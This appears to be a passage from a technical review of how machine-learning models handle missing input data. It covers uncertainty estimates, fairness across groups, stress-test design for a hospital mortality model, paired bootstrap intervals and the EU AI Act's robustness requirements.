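*Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) uses multiple imputation to widen the prediction intervals of solar power forecasts. The method makes a prediction from each set of plausible values for the missing inputs, then adds the variance between these predictions to the model's usual error variance. In the two-input example, this gives the correct variance, 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61.

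The result depends on the plausible values having the right spread. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) checked this for several imputation methods with 30% of values missing completely at random (MCAR). MIWAE, a network that produces a full distribution for each missing value, was generally well calibrated. OT-Impute filled in accurate values but gave ranges of the wrong size, so accurate imputation doesn't guarantee accurate uncertainty estimates.

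*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead gives more weight to calibration records that resemble the test records. In a simulation with one fixed mask and a 90% target, coverage was 86% without weights, 89–90% with exact weights and 93% with estimated weights. Exact weights are available only in simulations, and coverage fell below the target when the weights were poorly estimated.

*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It widens a patient's interval according to the estimated importance of the missing modalities, and a setting β controls the strength of this effect. This moves the width in the right direction, but the right width also depends on how strongly the missing inputs correlate with the observed ones. In the example, x₂ always has a coefficient of 1,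 but losing it adds a variance of 0.36 if its correlation with x₁ is 0.8 and 1.0 if the correlation is 0.

Standard recalibration doesn't solve the separate problem of missingness bias. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's raw scores by the same number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted class. It lowered the bias only from 0.170 to 0.165 in the chest X-ray test by Sridhar and colleagues.

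Accurate uncertainty estimates matter most when a system can abstain, declining to predict and referring the case to a person. Suppose the system abstains whenever the interval is wider than 2. In the two-input example, a model with mean filling never abstains, because its interval is 1.64 wide with or without x₂. The correct width when x₂ is missing is 2.57, so the model should abstain on every record that lacks x₂.

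*Impute With Confidence* (2025) applies abstention one step earlier, when imputing time series. The method fills a gap only if the imputation model's uncertainty is below a threshold, and leaves the others empty. To choose possible thresholds, it deletes known values from validation records and measures the model's uncertainty about each one. The final predictor must then handle the remaining gaps.

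### Equal deletion, unequal harm

Abstention disadvantages people whose records are often incomplete, since they would get fewer predictions. Even without abstention, the same deletion rate can harm one group more than another.

Suppose a model flags a disease if a patient has a positive blood test or chest pain. The blood test is positive for 90% of the patients with the disease. Chest pain occurs, independently of the test result, in 80% of the men with the disease but only 40% of the women. The true positive rate is another name for recall. If half of the patients with the disease are women, deleting half of their blood tests has these effects:

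| Tests deleted, men | Tests deleted, women | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Equal deletion raises the difference from 0.04 to 0.22 because the women's other input is less informative. The last three rows have the same overall missing rate, so a tester who reported only that rate and the average score would miss most of this. Much of the women's loss here comes from lost information, and a better model could not avoid it without raising more false alarms.

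### Shades-of-Null

Arif Khan and colleagues ran the largest test of group differences under missing data, using a benchmark called Shades-of-Null. They combined 15 ways of handling missing values, seven datasets and six types of model in 29,736 pipelines. Each pipeline injects missing values, handles them, and then trains and scores a model. The datasets cover lending, hiring, education, marketing and health care. The handling methods range from dropping incomplete records to filling gaps with medians, random forests or neural networks.

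They measured F1, the difference in true positive rate between a disadvantaged group and everyone else, and label stability. For label stability, they trained 50 models on random 80% samples of the training data and compared the answers for each person:

label stability = |number of yes answers − number of no answers| / 50.

If 45 models answer yes and five answer no, the stability is 0.8.

The MAR gaps are deliberately unequal, to imitate disadvantaged people who withhold information that might hurt them. In the diabetes data, the listed missing-data rates for family history are 20% for women and 10% for men, under an overall rate of 30%. These are probably shares of all records, because each such pair adds up to 30%, and the rates within each group couldn't both be below the overall rate. Women make up 38% of this dataset, so about 53% of the women and 16% of the men would then lack the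 entry.

When training and test data had the same kind of gaps, no method was always best. MissForest, the neural method DataWig and an automated model search usually had the highest F1, but filling with the median or most common value was often competitive. Dropping incomplete records was the worst choice and lowered F1 by up to 0.1 on the diabetes data. Good predictions did not require accurate imputation. On the same data, some methods recovered the missing categories almost perfectly and another got nearly all of them wrong, but the resulting models had similar F1 scores.

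The difference in true positive rate between groups mostly stayed close to that of a model trained on complete data, so existing differences remained, such as one of about 0.2 between age groups in the bank marketing data. The unequal MAR gaps and the MNAR gaps harmed fairness only slightly more than MCAR gaps did, perhaps partly because the models had trained on the same unequal gaps.

Arif Khan and colleagues then changed the missing rate or the cause of the gaps between training and testing. They held the test rate at 30% while varying the training rate from 10% to 50%, and then did the reverse. The detailed results come from a single type of model, a random forest, on the diabetes dataset:

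| Change | F1 | Difference in true positive rate | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gaps in training | Fell by about 10% when dropping incomplete records, and by about 5% at most with nearly all other methods | Rose or fell, with no consistent pattern | Fell most when dropping records or filling gaps by clustering |
| More gaps in testing | Fell with most methods, but not missForest | Rose with three methods, including DataWig; steady with missForest, automated search and NOMI | Little change, except with clustering |

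The second row corresponds to a stress test with extra missing data. Its results are more reassuring than the paper's general conclusion that fairness is highly sensitive to missingness shift, because three of the more accurate imputation methods kept the group difference steady as the test missingness rate rose. Changing the training rate had less predictable effects. With MCAR gaps in training, missForest preserved the original group difference only when the training and test rates matched, but with MAR gaps it did so only when they differed.

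Some of this irregularity may be noise. The diabetes dataset has 905 usable records, which leaves about 270 for testing, and only about 33 of those are women with diabetes. One more missed case among them changes the difference by 0.03. A pattern in this dataset is also weak evidence about neural networks or larger populations.

The steady label stability is weak evidence that a model handles extra missing data well. It measures whether the 50 models agree, and they can agree on a wrong prediction. If the tester deleted every input, each model would make the same prediction for everyone. In a dataset where 29% of people have diabetes, nearly all 50 models would probably predict "no". Label stability would then be close to 1, and the difference in true positive rate between the groups would be close to 0, but only because the true positive rate itself would be close to 0 for both groups.

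## How should a fair stress test be designed?

Suppose a smaller hospital wants to use a frozen network with fifteen inputs, like the surgical mortality model. It can measure only twelve of the inputs and hasn't decided which twelve. The tester has records of 10,000 patients the network didn't train on, of whom 230 (2.3%) died. About 36% of the input values in these records are naturally missing. The scores given below for this hospital are invented.

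### The question and the gaps

The tester should first write down what the hospital needs to know and what result would be good enough. Here the question could be whether the network keeps an AUROC of at least 0.80 after losing any three inputs. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes it too easy to pick one that the network passes.

A fair stress test needs both realistic and severe gaps in the data. If the hospital already has records with known outcomes, the tester can score the network on them directly and inject gaps only to simulate situations that haven't happened yet, such as the hospital dropping a medical test. If the hospital's records lack outcomes, the tester can copy their masks, which mark the missing values, onto records with known outcomes.

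To find severe gaps, the tester has to measure the damage each pattern does, because a pattern that sounds harmful may not be. In the income data of Schelter and colleagues, the model performed better when marital status was missing not at random than when it was missing for other reasons. Trying a few rules at random can miss the most damaging ones, as Zhu and colleagues showed for training data with a guided search. A hospital could run a similar search on its test data and exclude gaps that its software would never accept.

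The tester should leave the natural gaps as they are. If the gaps were filled first, the test could delete guessed values as if they had been observed. Using only complete records changes which patients are tested. When Çallı and colleagues tested their COVID-19 network on the six inputs that most hospitals could measure, they kept only the 258 of 488 patients who had all six, and the share with COVID-19 rose from 60% to 69%. The effect would be larger in the surgical data, where two thirds of the patients lack the liver tests.

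### Preparing the models

Every model should receive the same masks. The simplest way is to save the masks in a file, with one row per patient, and apply them to each model's inputs. A shared random seed is less reliable, because two programs can use the same seed and still draw different masks if they process the patients in different orders.

Each model should then handle the gaps as its developers intended, using the code that will run in the hospital. Schelter and colleagues describe a company that prepared its training data and its live data in two separate cloud environments. Over time, the two versions of the code came to differ, which introduced errors that were hard to detect. A stress test that uses only the training code would miss such errors.

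The comparison should include some simple baselines:

- The average risk for every patient. With 2.3% deaths, this has a squared error of 0.0225.
- A logistic regression with mean filling and missing indicators.
- A small model that uses only the inputs the hospital is certain to have. Removing other inputs can't affect it, so its score is a horizontal line on the degradation curve. Wherever the network falls below that line, the hospital would do better with the small model.

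To estimate the excess loss, the tester also needs to retrain several kinds of model and use the best one as a reference. Only these reference models, not the model being tested, should train on gaps from the test's mask generator.

For all other models, the mask generator should stay secret until training and tuning are over. Tuning is easy to overlook. Çallı and colleagues trained each of their five designs with ten deletion rates, from 0% to 90%. They picked the best rate for each design using validation patients masked with 419 combinations of inputs, nearly all drawn at random, and then built the test masks by almost the same rule. The chosen rates ranged from 20% to 70%, so the choice mattered. Every design was tuned the same way, so the ranking is fair for random gaps. It is less informative about other gaps, for which the best training rate could be different. Their two clinically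 chosen sets of inputs are a better check because they were not drawn at random.

In the hospital example, the developers could train and tune with scattered random deletions while a colleague prepares the feature removals and copied masks. If one developer already knows which inputs the hospital lacks, it is sensible to train for that case, but the other developers should get the same information.

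### Complete pipelines or identical inputs

There are two legitimate ways to compare networks. The tester can compare complete pipelines, each with its own way of handling gaps, or give the networks the same filled-in values. Suppose the AUROC after removing three inputs is:

| | Own handling of gaps | Same filled-in values |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Network B | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The hospital will be running a complete pipeline, so it should look at the first column and choose A. A researcher who wants to know why A is better also needs the second column. Given the same values, A has no advantage, so its lead probably comes from how it handles missing data.

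In the second comparison, if A learned from missingness indicators, removing them at test time gives it a kind of input it has never seen. The tester should therefore train a version of each network with the shared imputation method, then freeze both. This comparison still removes the main strength of a design that uses the mask, so a poor result is not a reason to reject the complete pipeline.

The imputation method can also matter more for one model than for another. With 30% of the rows in the Adult training data damaged, Zhu and colleagues found that AUROC varied between data-cleaning methods by about 0.3 for a neural network but only 0.1 for a random forest. A comparison with a single imputation method could therefore favor either model, depending on the method. Repeating it with two or three methods would show whether the ranking holds.

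### Patients, masks and training runs

A test score would change with different patients or with different masks, and the tester has to estimate both kinds of variation. Let dᵢⱼ be the difference in squared error between two models for patient i when feature set j is missing. It can be split into

dᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the average difference, aᵢ depends on the patient, bⱼ depends on the feature set, and eᵢⱼ is what remains. With n patients and k randomly drawn feature sets, the variance of the average difference is

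σₐ²/n + σ_b²/k + σₑ²/(nk).

The middle term doesn't contain n. If the tester removes whole features, every patient loses the same inputs, so more patients can't make up for having tried too few feature sets. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 for patients, 2 for feature sets and 20 for the remainder, with all squared errors multiplied by 1,000 to make them easier to read. The standard error of the average difference is then:

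| Patients | Sets of three features | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | All 455 | 0.20 |

Using ten times as many patients barely reduces the standard error, while using ten times as many feature sets cuts it by more than half. The middle term disappears in the last row because no feature set is left out.

Scattered deletion usually needs only a few repeats. Each patient gets a separate mask, so one pass through the test set already averages over 10,000 masks. After those few repeats, the number of patients is the main limit on precision.

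Training adds a third kind of variation. The hospital can ignore this variation because it is buying one trained network. But a researcher who claims that a design is robust should train it several times and test each version, because a single trained network can be unrepresentative, as with PatchTST in the sensor-fault tests.

### Testing every set of three

Three of fifteen features can be removed in

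15 × 14 × 13 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 455

ways, so there is no reason to sample. With 10,000 patients this takes 4.55 million predictions, which is little work for a small network. Even all 4,943 ways of removing one to five features are manageable. The number grows quickly with more inputs. Çallı and colleagues had 28, which gives 3,276 sets of three and more than 268 million combinations in total, so they had to sample.

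Models that combine only a few modalities are the easiest to test completely. *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all seven combinations of speech content, voice and video. On one set of recorded conversations, a competing method called Corr-KD had the second-best F1 of seven methods with all three modalities (72.6 out of 100) but the worst with video alone (22.8). An average over the seven combinations would hide this difference.

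The reference takes the most computation, because a separate one for each set means training 455 models. The tester can use a fast method such as boosted trees for all of them, and train networks only for the sets that matter most. The tester can also train a single reference on all 455 sets in random order, though it may do worse on any one set than a reference trained for that set alone.

Picking the worst set by its measured score tends to exaggerate the harm, because the lowest score is partly due to chance. Suppose all 455 sets were equally harmful, and each measured AUROC had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 455 scores would still be about 0.06 below the true value. The actual bias is smaller because the same patients appear in every test, which makes the errors correlated. The tester can avoid this bias by finding the worst set with half of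 the patients and scoring it on the other half.

### Paired bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with other patients by drawing new samples from the ones at hand. For the difference between two models, it works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 patients from the test set at random, allowing repeats. Each patient brings along all their masked copies.
2. If the feature sets are themselves a random sample, draw those with repeats too. Skip this step if the test covers every set.
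3. Score both models on this sample and subtract one score from the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

The interval is called paired because both models face the same patients and masks in every round. With 230 deaths among 10,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.016. Patients who are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so the two scores rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.007, compared with 0.023 if the tester had used different patients for each model. A tester who compared two separate intervals by eye would miss many real differences.

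Keeping each patient's copies together in step 1 is essential. If a test makes 1,000 masked copies of each patient's record, and the errors on any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, those copies contain about as much information as two independent patients. Treating them as 1,000 independent patients, as Çallı and colleagues' significance test did, would make the standard error of an average about 22 times too small. If a patient had several operations, all of that patient's records should also stay together.

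Resampling both patients and feature sets makes the bootstrap interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. But with only five or ten feature sets, the bootstrap can't reliably estimate how much scores differ between sets, so the tester should report the score for each one.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see what the average leaves out. For the hospital's network, the report on removing three features could look like this:

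| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing rate | 36% before deletion, 49% after, averaged over the sets |
| Added gaps | 13% of all values, or 20% of those that were present |
| Pattern | Whole features removed, all 455 sets of three |
| Placeholder | Training mean, with missing indicators |
| Absolute performance | AUROC 0.86 before and 0.82 after; squared error (× 1,000) 18.0 before and 20.0 after |
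| Excess loss | At least 0.8, since the best reference had an error of 19.2 |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the drop in AUROC: 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Worst feature set | Heart rate, blood pressure and glucose: AUROC 0.71, interval 0.66 to 0.76 |
| Results by group | Men: AUROC from 0.86 to 0.83. Women: from 0.86 to 0.80 |

The excess loss and the results by group need intervals as well. If only 95 of the 230 deaths were women, a difference of 0.03 between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

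This network doesn't meet the hospital's requirement, because its AUROC falls below 0.80 for at least one set of three missing inputs. But the hospital can use the 455 scores to find which three inputs it could most safely give up. If the AUROC is 0.85 without three particular liver tests, the hospital can drop those tests and keep the network.

Results for a network that gives prediction intervals need another row for coverage, measured under the same gaps. A mathematical guarantee can't replace this measurement. Zhu and colleagues searched for gaps that would break CP-MDA-Nested, the correction by Zaffran and colleagues that keeps every calibration record. With less than 30% of one column missing from the training data, its coverage fell from 95% to 89% when the target was 95%, and from 82% to 74% when the target was 80%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to gaps that depended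 on the outcome, which the method assumes don't occur.

### Weighting the curve by the gaps expected in use

If the hospital knows roughly how often each situation will occur, it can use those shares to weight the degradation curve:

expected error = Σ w_g L_g,

where w_g is the share of patients with gap pattern g, L_g is the model's error under that pattern, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose the hospital manages to measure all fifteen inputs after all, but some still go missing now and then. The squared errors of two networks, again multiplied by 1,000, are:

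| Further inputs missing | Expected share of patients | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| One | 25% | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Three | 10% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Five, when the laboratory is down | 5% | 26.0 | 20.5 |
| Unweighted average | | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| Weighted average | | 18.7 | 19.2 |

B has the lower unweighted average, but A is better for the mix of patients the hospital expects. The weights are estimates, so the tester should check how much they would have to change for B to be better. If the laboratory were down for more than about 12% of patients, and the other shares shrank in proportion, B would be better.

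The hospital could also use both networks. During an outage, A does worse than assigning everyone the average risk, which has an error of 22.5. Using A when at most one further input is missing and B otherwise would lower the expected error to 18.4.

This calculation works for squared error but not for AUROC, which also compares patients with different gaps. For AUROC, the tester should build one test set with the expected mix of gaps and compute the score once.

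### What the law and reporting guidance require

In the EU, a hospital's model may be a high-risk system under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Switching to a second model during an outage would be one such plan. An explanatory recital, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, adds mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. A model that makes no prediction when too many inputs are missing would fit that description.

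Article 15 doesn't mention missing inputs, though they are an obvious kind of fault. It also doesn't set a deletion rate, a pattern of gaps or a minimum score. It leaves the methods of measurement to benchmarks, which the Commission is supposed to encourage.

These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

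- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, listed in Annex I.

Medical devices belong to the second group. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a system covered by both annexes should follow the product's assessment procedure. The later date would therefore normally apply to a mortality model sold as a medical device, if the device needs an outside assessment. The rules for devices may change again. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* page describes a Commission proposal to stop applying most high-risk requirements to them directly.

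A technical standard could eventually settle some of the details. Developers who follow an official European standard under the Act are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. By October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Work on a separate standard for robustness began on 4 August 2026, according to the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Until it is finished, developers have to choose and defend their own tests.

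The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. Researchers following it describe how they handled missing data and how users should deal with inputs that are unavailable or of poor quality. Because it covers only reporting, it doesn't require a stress test or define a good result. A researcher could meet it by writing that the software fills gaps with the mean, without testing how well that works.

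Collins and colleagues also say that the patients used to evaluate a model should represent those it will be used for, and should not have been used to train, tune or choose it. Test records with realistic gaps can represent those patients, but records with deliberately severe gaps can't, so the tester should report the severe results separately and leave them out of any estimate of how the model will perform in ordinary use.
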